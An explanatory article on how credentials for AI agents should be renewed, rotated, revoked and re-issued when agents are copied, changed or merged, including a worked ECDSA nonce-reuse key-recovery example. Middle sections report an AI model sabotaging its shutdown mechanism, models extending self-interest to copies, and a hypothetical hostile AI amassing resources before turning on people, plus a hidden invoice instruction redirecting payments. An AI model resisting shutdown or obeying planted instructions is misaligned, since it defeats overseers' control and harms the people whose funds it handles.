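# Updating, Revoking and Re-issuing Credentials for AI Agents That Can Be Copied, Modified or Merged

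## How credentials work, and what they assume about their holder

A credential is signed data, or a secret, that lets its holder prove an identity or a permission. A passport is a paper example, and computers use cryptographic keys, certificates and access tokens. Many standards cover how organisations should create, replace and withdraw these digital credentials. Those standards were designed for credentials held by employees, companies and machines.

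AI agents now need credentials as well. An agent is a program in which an AI model works through a task by calling software tools, such as those for reading a mailbox, querying a database or ordering a payment. Businesses are deploying agents rapidly, and Fisher (2026) argues in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that agents need a strong identity foundation. This is difficult because an operator can copy an agent, swap the model inside it, return it to last week's version or combine it with another agent, none of which can be done to an employee. After any of these changes, somebody has to decide which keys and permissions remain valid.

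### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Most of these credentials use a key pair. The owner generates two related keys, keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. Knowing the public key does not help anyone work out the private one. To sign a message, the owner's software computes a value, the digital signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

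Software that signs a message usually starts by reducing it to a digest. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of NIST's general guide, describes a digest as a condensed, fixed-length representation of the input. With a well-designed method, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same digest. Even without a signature, comparing two digests is a quick way to find out whether a file, or an agent's prompt, has changed.

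A public key is a number, and a certificate links it to a name. The usual certificate format, X.509, dates from 1988. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies the version for the internet, in which a certificate contains the names of the holder and the issuer, the holder's public key, a serial number, and a start and end date. The issuer, the party that creates a credential and can withdraw it, signs all of this with its own private key. The verifier is the party that checks a credential before granting access or acting on a request.

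Suppose a bank is the verifier and receives a signed payment order. Its software fetches the signer's certificate, checks that it is in date, and checks the issuer's signature on it using an issuer's public key that the bank already trusts. It uses the signer's public key, which is in the certificate, to check the signature on the order. It should also check whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, by consulting a published list or asking a server. The signer has to keep the private key secret, but not the certificate. Cooper and colleagues note that certificates can travel over untrusted networks and sit in unsecured storage, because any change to one would invalidate the issuer's signature.

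An access token is a piece of data that stands for a set of permissions, usually for a short time. The issuer gives it to the holder, who presents it with each request. The common kind is the bearer token, which the verifier accepts without further proof. Anyone who copies a bearer token can therefore use its permissions, whereas a copied certificate is useless without the matching private key. Some issuers tie a token to a key pair, and the holder must then also prove possession of the private key.

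### One credential from issuance to re-issuance

A clerk in accounts payable, for example, might digitally sign payment orders to suppliers. To request a certificate, the clerk's computer generates a key pair and sends the public key to the issuer in a request signed with the new private key, which proves that the clerk has that key. Someone also has to check that the applicant is the clerk. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework* (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2003) mentions a corporate identification badge as possible evidence. The issuer then signs a certificate that is valid for, say, one year. Checking a person against documents takes the most work, so many of the later procedures are designed to avoid repeating it.

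Renewal happens when the year is nearly up. As Chokhani and colleagues use the term, it means that the issuer signs a new certificate with the same public key and the same details about the clerk, which in effect only gives the clerk more time.

Key rotation, which the standards call re-keying, replaces the key pair itself. Barker and Barker give several reasons for doing it. The old key may have leaked, its cryptoperiod (the time span for which it is authorised) may be running out, or the organisation may want to limit how much data any one key protects. They want the new key to be independent of the old one. If software derived each key from its predecessor, a thief who had one key and knew the method could compute all the later ones, and their draft bars US federal applications from deriving keys this way. The clerk need not show the badge again for a routine rotation. Chokhani and colleagues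 describe a request that contains the new key and that the clerk signs with the current one. The issuer accepts control of the current key as proof of a right to the new certificate. This is convenient, but it also means that anyone who controls the current key can obtain the next one.

Modification keeps the same key and changes the details, for instance when the clerk takes a new name or moves to another role. Barker and Barker let the holder register the same public key again with the new details if the key has not been compromised and its cryptoperiod has not ended. Terminology varies. Gable's *ACME Renewal Information (ARI) Extension*, a standard for web-server certificates, uses "renewal" for any combination of renewal, re-keying and modification.

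Renewal, rotation and modification replace one working credential with another, but revocation ends a credential's validity before its expiry date without a replacement. A credential might be revoked because the clerk resigns or loses the smart card that contains the key, or because someone suspects a leak. The reason affects whether earlier signatures can still be trusted. If the clerk has just resigned, Barker and Barker think it may be appropriate for verifiers to go on honouring orders signed before the revocation date. If the key has leaked, nobody can be certain who signed what, so someone has to assess whether the earlier signatures still count.

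Revoking a credential does not change its private key. The key can still produce mathematically correct signatures, and only a verifier who has learned of the revocation will refuse them. This is one reason Barker and Barker tell organisations, as a separate step, to destroy every copy of a private key as soon as they no longer need it.

A certificate includes its end date when the issuer signs it, so any verifier with a working clock can enforce the expiry, even after losing contact with the issuer.

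Re-issuance means giving a new credential to a holder, or to the holder's successor, after a change, an expiry or a revocation. The amount of checking required depends on the reason for re-issuance. After a routine change, the issuer can still rely on the old key to verify the request. After a leak it cannot, because the thief could sign the request as well as the holder could. For re-keying after a revocation, Chokhani and colleagues suggest using the same process as the initial identity check. Barker and Barker's rules allow a key to be registered again if it was withdrawn only because the holder's details had changed, but never if it was compromised.

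### Three assumptions about the holder

All of this depends on three assumptions, which hold well enough for clerks and web servers that practitioners seldom need to state them.

Credentials assume that only one holder has the private key. Barker and Barker write that it remains under the "sole control" of its owner. A signature check shows only that somebody used the key, so a verifier can conclude that the clerk used it only if nobody else has it. This is a reasonable assumption for an employee who keeps the key on a smart card in a wallet, and an employee who loses the card will usually notice. Backups, which Barker and Barker permit for some private keys, are a partial exception, but they are kept in storage and not used for signing. Barker and Barker also suggest keeping a record of who shares a key, so that somebody can eventually destroy all the copies.

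Issuers assume that the holder stays the same while the credential is valid. According to Cooper and colleagues, an issuer that signs a certificate for a year expects it to be in use for the whole year. The exceptions they give are a change of name, the end of a job, and a known or suspected leak of the key. Someone in the organisation usually hears about these events. A clerk may become more skilled or more careless over a year, but the change is gradual, and the clerk's mind is not replaced overnight while the badge stays the same.

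Administrators routinely update a web server's software and keep its certificate. This causes little trouble because the certificate names a web address, not a particular version of the software. Whether a holder has "stayed the same" therefore depends on what the credential names. Chokhani and colleagues note that, for devices generally, the issuer usually answers to the person or organisation that controls the device.

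Credential systems assume that each holder has one known successor or none. Gable's standard applies this assumption to web servers that obtain their certificates automatically. When a server's software orders a new certificate, it can include a "replaces" field that identifies the old one. The issuer should then check that both certificates belong to the same account, that they share at least one identifier, such as a web address, and that no other valid order has already replaced the old certificate. If one has, the issuer should refuse the new order with the error "alreadyReplaced". The field holds only one old certificate, so each certificate can have at most one recorded predecessor and one recorded successor. The safeguard is modest because operators can leave the field out. Gable justifies relying on it on the grounds that most renewals have a clear predecessor, which is true for web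 servers.

In Barker and Barker's example of a holder with no successor, a man named John Wilson retires on Friday, and on Monday the organisation hires his son, also named John Wilson. The son should get different identification information, because sharing his father's name does not entitle him to his father's permissions.

### An agent that pays invoices

Now suppose the company gives the clerk's job to an AI agent. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with purchase orders and signs payment orders. It consists of a model and a configuration, meaning the prompt, tools, memory rules, permissions and surrounding code that make the model into this particular agent. An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own memory and history. The company's identity service, the issuer, has certified the agent's public key and given the agent permission to spend 100 units in total.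 The company's payment service, the verifier, pays if the signature is valid and the payment is within the remaining budget.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) begins with an agent that may submit payments and spend at most 100 units in total. A total is harder to enforce than the limits that certificates usually express. For example, Chokhani and colleagues describe a policy under which a certificate is suitable for trades within a given price range, and a verifier can check each trade separately. To enforce a total, someone has to keep count across all the payments and know whose payments to count together.

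Suppose the company copies the agent to clear a backlog. If the private key is copied too, both instances sign with the same key and the payment service cannot tell them apart. If the issuer instead treats each copy as a successor with the original's full permission, Zhu and Wang point out that the pair can spend 200 units without either exceeding its own limit.

Or suppose the company replaces the agent's model with a newer one. The key, name and dates stay the same, so every check still succeeds, even though a different model now judges whether an invoice is genuine.

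A merger also breaks the line of succession, because the merged agent has two predecessors. If the company combines the invoice agent with one that maintains the list of approved suppliers, and the merged agent keeps both sets of permissions, it can approve a supplier and then pay that supplier. The company had not allowed either original agent to do both.

An agent and its credential can be copied separately. An engineer can duplicate the invoice agent's model, prompt and memory on a second machine while the private key stays locked in hardware on the first. The duplicate will read invoices as the original does, but it cannot sign payments. In Zhu and Wang's model, identical content does not imply identical authority, because an operator can install the same software twice, restore it after a revocation, or launch it under two unrelated grants. A thief can also copy only the key file and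 sign payments with a ten-line script that contains no AI. If the key file is on the machine's disk, an administrator who takes a snapshot of the whole machine copies both the agent and its key.

Surplus instances and stolen keys need different remedies. Deleting a surplus instance does not stop a thief from using a stolen key. Revoking the certificate stops the thief once the payment service receives notice of the revocation, but it also stops the legitimate agent until the issuer certifies a new key.

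## What the credential names: model, configuration, instance or owner

The company has to decide what the name in the invoice agent's certificate refers to, because that determines which changes require a new certificate. If the name refers to the job of paying invoices, much as a web server's certificate refers to an address, the company can replace the model and keep the certificate. If it refers to the particular model that the finance department tested, the company should revoke the certificate when it stops using that model. If it refers to one running copy, a second copy needs its own certificate.

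### Four levels

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four levels at which an AI agent can have an identity and warns that people who confuse them end up with the wrong tools.

At the model level, the identity consists of the trained model's architecture, the record of its training data, and its weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. A digest of the weights stays the same across deployments until someone retrains the model, so an invoice agent and a customer-service chatbot that run on the same weights have the same model-level identity. A permission to spend 100 units cannot sensibly attach to the model, because everyone who ran the model would share the permission. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that this is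 only a disclosure. The card does not prove that a given agent runs on the model it describes.

Otsuka and colleagues call the configuration the "agent level" and also include in it any persona file and the credentials the operator has assigned to the agent. A digest of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) can identify the configuration. The operator can change any of these parts, and two agents can share all of them. Otsuka and colleagues say most identity-related weaknesses arise at this level, because an attacker can slip instructions into what the agent reads, steal its credentials or abuse its tools without touching the model. If an agent obeyed a hidden instruction in an invoice to pay a different account, the digest would still match, because the instruction need not alter any configured file.

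At the workload level, a credential identifies one particular execution, such as a process running on one machine. The best-known tool for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Its software checks properties of the process requesting a credential, then issues a short-lived certificate or token. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once, and this method lets the infrastructure tell them apart. However, the credential identifies only the process and doesn't guarantee what the process will do. A SPIFFE credential can show the payment service that a request came from an approved program on an approved machine, even if the model made the request because of a forged invoice.

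At the delegated level, the identity consists of what a person or organisation has authorised the software to do. The usual credential is an access token under OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one program use a person's account on another. Each further delegation should narrow the permissions. Otsuka and colleagues treat this level as compatible with the other three, since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry a delegated permission. The invoice agent's 100 units belong at this level, and the finance director could cancel them without changing anything else about the agent.

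Many organisations are not yet choosing between levels. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate holders of an identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, secret strings that a program sends with its requests. The others let agents use human employees' credentials. A shared key does not distinguish between the programs that have it, so the company can revoke it only for all of them together. When an agent uses an employee's credential, the payment log shows the employee's name. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which include ordinary software accounts as well as agents. It found 144 non-human identities for every human one. At that ratio, few companies can expect a manager to remember what each credential was for.

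An issuer can use more than one level. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity and verifiable claims, such as the signature of its current code and model. A verifier would check both the identity and the claims each time the agent performed a critical operation. The payment service would then detect if someone had swapped the invoice agent's model. However, every legitimate update also makes the credential out of date.

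### Identifiers for single instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) designed an identifier for instances. They define an instance by a user and a history of interaction, so one person's chat session with a chatbot is an instance. They chose to identify instances because two instances of the same system can behave quite differently as a result of their users' instructions, an attack or a malfunction. An instance does not match the workload level exactly, because a single server process may handle many people's chats.

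An ID in their scheme contains an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any information that might help somebody decide how to deal with the instance. They suggest the format `system_identifier:instance_identifier` for the identifier. All instances of a system share the first half, which changes if the operator changes the underlying model, and each instance has its own second half. The attributes could include a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

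Chan and colleagues illustrate the links with telephone fraud. A user starts an agent, which creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different AI companies, and each sub-agent phones victims. If every sub-agent has to present an ID that links back to the first agent, investigators can trace one call record back to the user behind all the calls. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time in this case.

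Under Chan and colleagues' definition, regenerating a chatbot's reply creates a new instance. Suppose a user regenerates the reply at step t and continues the conversation from both versions. The two branches share only the history before step t. If the user persuades the second branch to ignore its safety rules, anyone dealing with that branch would want to know, but the event has no bearing on the first branch. A common ID would mix up their records. Chan and colleagues therefore give each branch its own ID and link both to the ancestor, whose history is relevant to both.

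The argument depends on the branches not affecting each other, but Chan and colleagues note that two branches might change the same thing in the world, for example by using the same bank account. The invoice agent's branches would do this, since they would share one budget. Separate IDs would let the payment service see which branch paid, but someone would still have to add up the payments.

They apply similar reasoning to other events. They tentatively suggest that an instance keep its old ID when an operator saves and later reloads it, because the earlier incidents and context are still relevant. If software combines several instances into one, the combination gets a new ID linked to its constituents, which may keep running alongside it. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, can change how the whole system behaves, so the fine-tuned version gets a new system identifier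 linked to the old one.

These rules all work only if the company running the system notices the event. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session, and no link will record where it came from. A user can also build a program that draws on two separate instances without the company's knowledge. An attacker can impersonate someone else by attaching their ID to the attacker's own instance. Chan and colleagues point to existing methods for binding an ID to an instance's output, but leave open whether the recipient has good reason to trust whoever wrote the ID.

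### Agents that outlast their models

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) starts with a personal assistant that its user keeps for years. The user may move it from a laptop to a server, between chat applications, and from one company's model to a competitor's, and still regard it as the same assistant. Zhao and Zhao think the user is right, provided certain things carry over.

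Zhao and Zhao write the lasting part of the agent at time t as P(t) = (I, M, B). Here I is the stored description of the agent's identity, M is its memory and unfinished work, and B is what they call its body, which consists of its code, prompts, tools and policies. They treat the model as replaceable, along with the machine and the software that connects the model to its tools. When an operator replaces only those parts, the versions of I and B must stay the same. The memory may grow, but the new memory must be a traceable continuation of the old one. The operator can also change the identity description or the code, but only as a separate step with its own authorisation.

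These conditions are not enough to pick out one agent. If an engineer copies the agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, memory and past, and both can meet the conditions. Zhao and Zhao therefore also require that somebody with the authority to decide has made one of them the continuation. During a move, their procedure stops the old execution and raises a counter before activating the new execution. Cooperating services then reject anything bearing the old number. The procedure does not restrain a hostile copy that has its own working credentials. Zhao and Zhao say that restraining one requires somebody to revoke the credentials or the outside services to enforce the counter themselves.

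Zhao and Zhao tested the design on Enoch, their open-source agent. One Enoch agent kept its identity, memory, code version and old task numbers when they moved it to another host, switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and changed its chat application. In a supervised study, it also completed five round trips from Codex to another system, Muse, and back. When they interrupted a task, the agent resumed from its saved state, rejected a late reply from before the interruption, and recorded the task as completed once. The trials were few, and they infer only that the records and the authority carried over, not that the agent behaved the same way on a different model.

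KunYuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoulAuth*, take a similar view of the systems that check identity. They give each long-lived agent a permanent identity record that stays the same when its keys, sessions and software change. A new key must not give the agent a new identity, and a later change must not alter who is recorded as responsible for last month's payments. They are most concerned that every cryptographic check could succeed and the system could still attribute the action to the wrong agent. In their design, a computation that exists for a single request doesn't need its own permanent record, because it can act under the identity of the application that started it. Their published software does not yet implement the whole design, and one of the gaps is in tying past events to the permanent record.

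Under the rules of Chan and colleagues, a new model means a new system identifier. These rules appear to conflict with the accounts above because they use the identifier for a different purpose. Chan and colleagues want to tell a stranger what to expect from the agent, which can change suddenly when the model does. Zhao and Zhao want to settle who may take over the agent's memory and unfinished work. A company can serve both purposes by keeping the invoice agent's name, so that the payment records stay continuous, and suspending its permission to spend 100 units until someone has tested the new model. KunYuan and colleagues leave room for this by insisting that a successful identity check establishes who is asking, not what the asker may do.

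### Thin and thick identity

As well as operators and verifiers, courts and regulators need to identify agents, usually after something has gone wrong. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a householder lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

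They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity ties each AI action to a human who is accountable for it, much as banking rules tie transactions to known customers. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into separate, lasting units, each with its own coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalize the right one.

One argument for thick identification, which picks out the agent itself, is that thin identification leads only to the responsible human, who may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. Even a careful owner cannot review every decision an agent makes, since people use agents to avoid that work. Arbel and colleagues compare a legal system that could punish only owners to one that could punish a supermarket chain when an employee commits murder, but never the employee, who was best placed to prevent it. They argue that an agent that pursues goals will adjust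 its behaviour if a penalty interferes with them, whether or not it is conscious.

They use a story about identical twins to explain why the penalty has to reach the right unit. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. Suppose Betty does not care what happens to Anna. Then punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour, and the law has to treat the twins as two people. Now suppose the twins want the same things and neither minds which of them succeeds. Anna will happily confess to what Betty did and pass her property to Betty before a court can seize it. To deter this pair, the law has to treat them as one and punish both. The correct count depends on how the twins' goals are related, not on how many bodies or names they have.

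The argument partly applies to credentials. If two copies of the invoice agent share a goal, revoking one copy's certificate will hardly deter them, because the other can carry on. But a company usually revokes a certificate to stop payments, and for that it only has to find the right keys. Thick identity matters when someone wants the threat of revocation to influence what an agent does.

It is uncertain whether copies of today's models share goals in this sense. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a statement that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The evidence is weak,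 because the added words also made the shutdown sound permanent, which might have raised resistance on its own.

To avoid having to look inside the agents, Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. A public registry would list each A-corp and its public keys. An AI manager would hold the main private key and issue narrower tokens to other AIs, allowing one to read network settings, for example, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature against the registry and the request against the token's limits. It would not need to determine whether two instances were "the same" agent, because the law would treat everything signed with the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's act. Arbel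 and colleagues expect that voluntary registration would fall short and that the law would eventually have to require it.

Disclosed ownership provides the thin identity. Owners would normally risk no more than their stake in the A-corp, although courts could hold them liable for more in cases such as fraud. The thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. An agent cannot run without paying for computing power, so the AI in charge has a reason to protect the A-corp's money and to give wide permissions only to AIs that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly will lose their assets and disappear. Arbel and colleagues predict that the survivors will each behave like a single agent with consistent aims.

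The most serious objection Arbel and colleagues consider is that this arrangement would help a patient, hostile AI, which could behave well for years, build up property in its A-corp, and turn against people once it was strong enough. They reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would at least keep them where courts can watch and confiscate them. A legal way to pursue its goals would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to resist it. This is a fair answer for an AI that still depends on assets within a court's reach, but it does not help much against one that waits until it no longer needs them. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps alone cannot solve the problem.

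Theft of the main key is also a problem. A thief who has it can act as the A-corp, which under the proposed rule is responsible for anything signed with its credentials. That gives the A-corp's managers a strong reason to guard the key, but the registry would still need a way to learn of a theft and tell every bank.

### What current schemes name

SPIFFE names workloads. In their review of standards, Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE, together with a related internet standards effort called WIMSE, as the only option ready for production use. SPIFFE covers identity and leaves permissions to other systems. The operator has some choice about what the name refers to. If all the replicas of one service share a SPIFFE name but have separate keys, the name alone will not show which replica made a payment.

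OAuth tokens name a delegated permission. Otsuka and colleagues find that these tokens work well when a person delegates to one program but poorly when that program delegates to another, as often happens in groups of agents. AIMS, a newer draft for agents, would combine two identities in one credential and manage an agent's whole lifecycle, but its security sections are unfinished. No standard in the review covers everything from an agent's first credential to its last.

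Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service, as the company documented it at the public preview in late 2025, gives each agent its own identity but no credential of its own. An administrator creates an "agent identity blueprint", a template for one kind of agent, and then creates individual agent identities from it. The software authenticates with the blueprint's credential and requests a token in the name of one particular agent. Administrators can therefore tell two invoice agents apart in the logs, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credential may be able to act as either of them. Revoking that credential affects every agent made from the blueprint.

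American guidance is still being developed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), a February concept paper, asks industry how organisations might identify agents and what metadata is essential. In another publication, NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the identity of the user or system that operates them. An agent would then have both its own name and a link to its owner. In October, NIST staff published a further post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

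### What each event does to each credential

The table below shows what happens to a credential at each level when an agent is copied, changed or merged. Two added rows cover the persistent agent and the registered owner. "Updated" means the issuer keeps the identifier and signs new details. "Replaced" means the issuer creates a new credential with a new identifier. The instance row largely follows the rules of Chan and colleagues, and the first two cells for the persistent agent follow Zhao and Zhao. The remaining cells follow from what each credential names.

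A credential that stays valid after an event such as copying may be the wrong one to rely on. A credential for the model stays valid after copying only because it doesn't distinguish between the copies. Nearly any change to the agent leaves an owner credential valid, since that credential contains almost no information about the agent. For the invoice agent, the company might use a lasting credential for the agent's name, a short-lived one for each instance (with its key locked in hardware where possible), and a separate token authorizing spending.

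| What the credential names | Copy | Change | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stays valid for every copy | Must be replaced if the weights change; stays valid if only the prompt or tools change | Stays valid if the merged agent runs on the same model; must be replaced if engineers combine two models into one |
| Configuration | Stays valid for every copy with the same configuration | Must be updated if the prompt, tools or policies change | Must be replaced, because the combined prompt and tools form a new configuration |
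| Running instance | Stays valid for the original; the copy needs its own, linked to the original's | Must be replaced if the operator starts a new instance; must be updated if the instance continues and the credential lists the changed part | Must be replaced for the merged instance, with links to both predecessors; the originals keep theirs if they go on running |
| Persistent agent | Stays valid for the authorised continuation; an independent copy needs a new one | Stays valid after a change of model or machine; must be updated after an authorised change of code or identity description | Must be replaced, with both predecessors on record |
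| Delegated permission | Stays valid for the original; the copy needs a new grant, and the total must not grow | Stays valid if the grant does not depend on the changed part; otherwise must be updated after a review | Must be replaced, after the owner decides what the combined agent may do |
| Registered owner | Stays valid | Stays valid unless the owner changes | Stays valid if both agents have the same owner; otherwise must be replaced |

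## Copying: what happens to keys when one agent becomes many

Whether a copy of the invoice agent can sign payments depends on where the private key was when somebody made the copy. The company might copy only the agent's files, the files along with a stored key, or the whole running machine, including everything in its memory.

### Copying files, keys and running machines

If an engineer copies the agent without its key, the payment service will reject the copy's orders. Digests can't show which agent is the copy, because identical files have identical digests. Somebody has to obtain a credential for the copy before it can pay anyone, and the payment service will then treat it as a new signer. Whoever requested the credential can be held responsible for the copy's payments if the issuer recorded who they were. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity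 binding and compares it to the registries that link number plates to drivers. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's name private and disclose it only when, for example, somebody takes legal action.

In practice, an agent's files often include its key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for agent credentials, cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Of these, 2,117 were valid. An engineer who copies a folder containing such a key copies the key too, and the payment service then receives valid orders that appear to come from one agent. The company named as the agent's owner is responsible for all of them, including any from a thief's copy, and the payment log cannot show which copy made which payment.

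Duplicating a running machine copies its access tokens, open network connections, half-finished tasks and any keys in memory. Cloud companies save time by starting machines from a snapshot, which is a saved record of the state of a virtual machine (a whole computer imitated in software). Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, report that loading and preparing a customer's program on Amazon's Lambda service often takes up to 60 seconds, whereas restoring a snapshot can take as little as 4 milliseconds. A snapshot also writes the machine's memory to storage, so a key that a programmer kept off the disk can end up in a file.

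Agents give operators another reason to copy running software, because copies let an agent try several approaches at once and keep the best. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software from NVIDIA that forks, or copies, a running container (a group of programs isolated from the rest of the computer) along with its memory, files and network state. In tests with a chip-design program, a fork took 1.03 seconds for one design and 3.01 seconds for a larger one. Saving and reloading the same sessions took 86.5 and 185.7 seconds. The software needs no administrator rights, and the programs inside the container get no sign that a fork has happened. The paper lists five other platforms that can fork a live environment.

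After such a fork, the payment service may receive messages from two clients that each continue the same conversation. Brooker and colleagues point out that common network protocols treat a client as a single entity, so the copies may have to reconnect. If the agent was about to pay an invoice, both copies may send the order. Many services guard against repeated orders with a request ID, a random value attached by the client, and act only once on requests with the same ID. If the agent chose the ID before the fork, both orders have it and the company pays once. But copies with identical memory may later generate the same "random" ID for two different invoices, and the service may then ignore one of the payments as a repeat.

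### Why nobody can tell the copies apart

A signature depends on the private key, the message and, in many schemes, a random number, so it doesn't identify the machine or process that computed it. The company could have each copy label its orders "copy A" or "copy B", but copy B has the same key and can sign an order labelled "copy A", as can anyone who steals the key. Labels help an honest company sort its own records, but they can't be relied on if somebody has tampered with a copy. Network addresses are not much more reliable, because they can change and several users may share one.

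Because the copies also present the same certificate, the issuer can't revoke it for one without revoking it for the other. The company can switch off a surplus copy on its own machine, but not one on a thief's machine.

To separate the copies, the company has to give new keys to the ones it wants to keep and then revoke the shared key. Ordinary rotation is not safe enough, because every copy can sign the request for the next key, and the thief's request may arrive first. The issuer needs other evidence of which copies are legitimate, such as an administrator's approval of a particular machine.

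### How copies can give the key away

Copying a running machine can expose its key even to people who never had access to it. Many signature schemes need a new secret number, usually called k, for each signature. Computers get k from a random number generator, which collects randomness from unpredictable events, such as the timing of network traffic, and stores it in memory. If an operator copies the memory, both copies start with the same randomness and may choose the same k.

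ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, is one widely used scheme with this weakness. The signer reduces the message to a digest h, chooses k, and computes a number r that depends only on k and public values. The signer then computes

s = (h + r·d)/k mod n

where d is the private key and n is a large public prime number. "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. Dividing by k means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k. The signature is the pair (r, s).

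Someone who sees one signature has one equation with two unknowns, k and d, and cannot solve it. A signature with a different k adds an equation but also another unknown. If two signatures on different messages use the same k, they give two equations in the same two unknowns, which anyone can solve.

Real systems use enormous values of n, but the calculation works the same way with n = 23. Suppose the private key is d = 7 and two copies of the invoice agent both choose k = 5, with r = 4. Copy A signs an order with digest 3, and copy B signs one with digest 10. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which is one more than 3 × 23.

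- Copy A: s = (3 + 4 × 7)/5 = 31/5. The remainder of 31 is 8, and 8 × 14 = 112, which leaves 20.
- Copy B: s = (10 + 4 × 7)/5 = 38/5. The remainder of 38 is 15, and 15 × 14 = 210, which leaves 3.

The signatures are (4, 20) and (4, 3), and the repeated 4 reveals that the copies used the same k. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the term r·d, which leaves

k = (3 − 10)/(20 − 3) = −7/17 mod 23.

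The remainder of −7 is 16 and the inverse of 17 is 19, so k is the remainder of 16 × 19 = 304, which is 5. Rearranging the signing equation for copy A then gives the private key:

d = (s·k − h)/r = (20 × 5 − 3)/4 = 97/4 mod 23.

The remainder of 97 is 5 and the inverse of 4 is 6, so d is the remainder of 5 × 6 = 30, which is 7. The attacker needed only two signed orders and public information to find d, and can now sign payments without the agent.

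If both copies sign exactly the same order with the same k, the signatures are identical and reveal nothing new. But the company copied the invoice agent to clear a backlog, so the copies will sign different orders.

### The snapshot experiments

Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggested in 2005 that reusing snapshots might cause security failures of this kind. In 2010, Ristenpart and Yilek showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that these failures happened with widely used software. They started the Apache web server in a virtual machine, took a snapshot and repeatedly restarted the machine from it. The server signed part of each new secure connection with DSA, an older scheme in which a repeated k exposes the key in the same way.

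Apache did add new data to its generator before each connection, but by default this was only the time in seconds, the process number and part of the program's working memory. A restored machine's clock resumes from the saved time, so two restarts could supply identical data if they answered a connection in the same second after resuming. Ristenpart and Yilek wrote a script that tried to connect every tenth of a second, and ran five trials for each set-up, which gave ten pairs to compare. An attacker needs only one pair that repeats the randomness used for signing. With VirtualBox, all ten pairs repeated it. VirtualBox was supposed to correct the restored machine's clock, but the server began answering before the correction. With VMware, between none and six of the ten pairs repeated it, depending on the set-up.

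Web browsers had a related problem. In all three trials, a restored copy of Firefox sent the same supposedly random secret to two different web servers, which would let either server read the other's session. Moving the mouse prevented this, because Firefox added fresh randomness after every 100 mouse events. An invoice agent running on a server gets no mouse input, so it would not have this protection.

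Programs that asked the operating system for randomness were not necessarily safer. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) describes cases in which Linux's generator produced the same bits each time a virtual machine resumed from the same snapshot.

### Fresh randomness and deterministic signing

One remedy is to add fresh randomness after every restoration, before the agent signs anything. To do this, the software inside the virtual machine must detect that the machine has been restored or copied. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit identifier for this purpose. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, changes the identifier whenever it clones a machine or returns one to an earlier state. The identifier stays the same after a reboot or a live move to other hardware, since neither produces a second copy.

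Since version 5.18, Linux has reseeded its random number generator when the machine's identifier changes. *Entropy for Clones*, part of the documentation for the open-source hypervisor Firecracker, warns of a short gap between a machine resuming and Linux reseeding. A program that requests a random number during this gap may get a stale one. Since version 6.8, Linux has also sent a notification when reseeding is complete, so programs can wait for it.

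Many programs have their own random number generators, which take a seed from the operating system and then run independently for speed. Reseeding Linux's own generator does not reseed these. *#snapsafety*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk, warned that such generators on two cloned machines could return identical bit streams. *Random generator state cloning*, guidance for the cryptographic library Mbed TLS, therefore requires the operating system and every program with its own generator to reseed after cloning.

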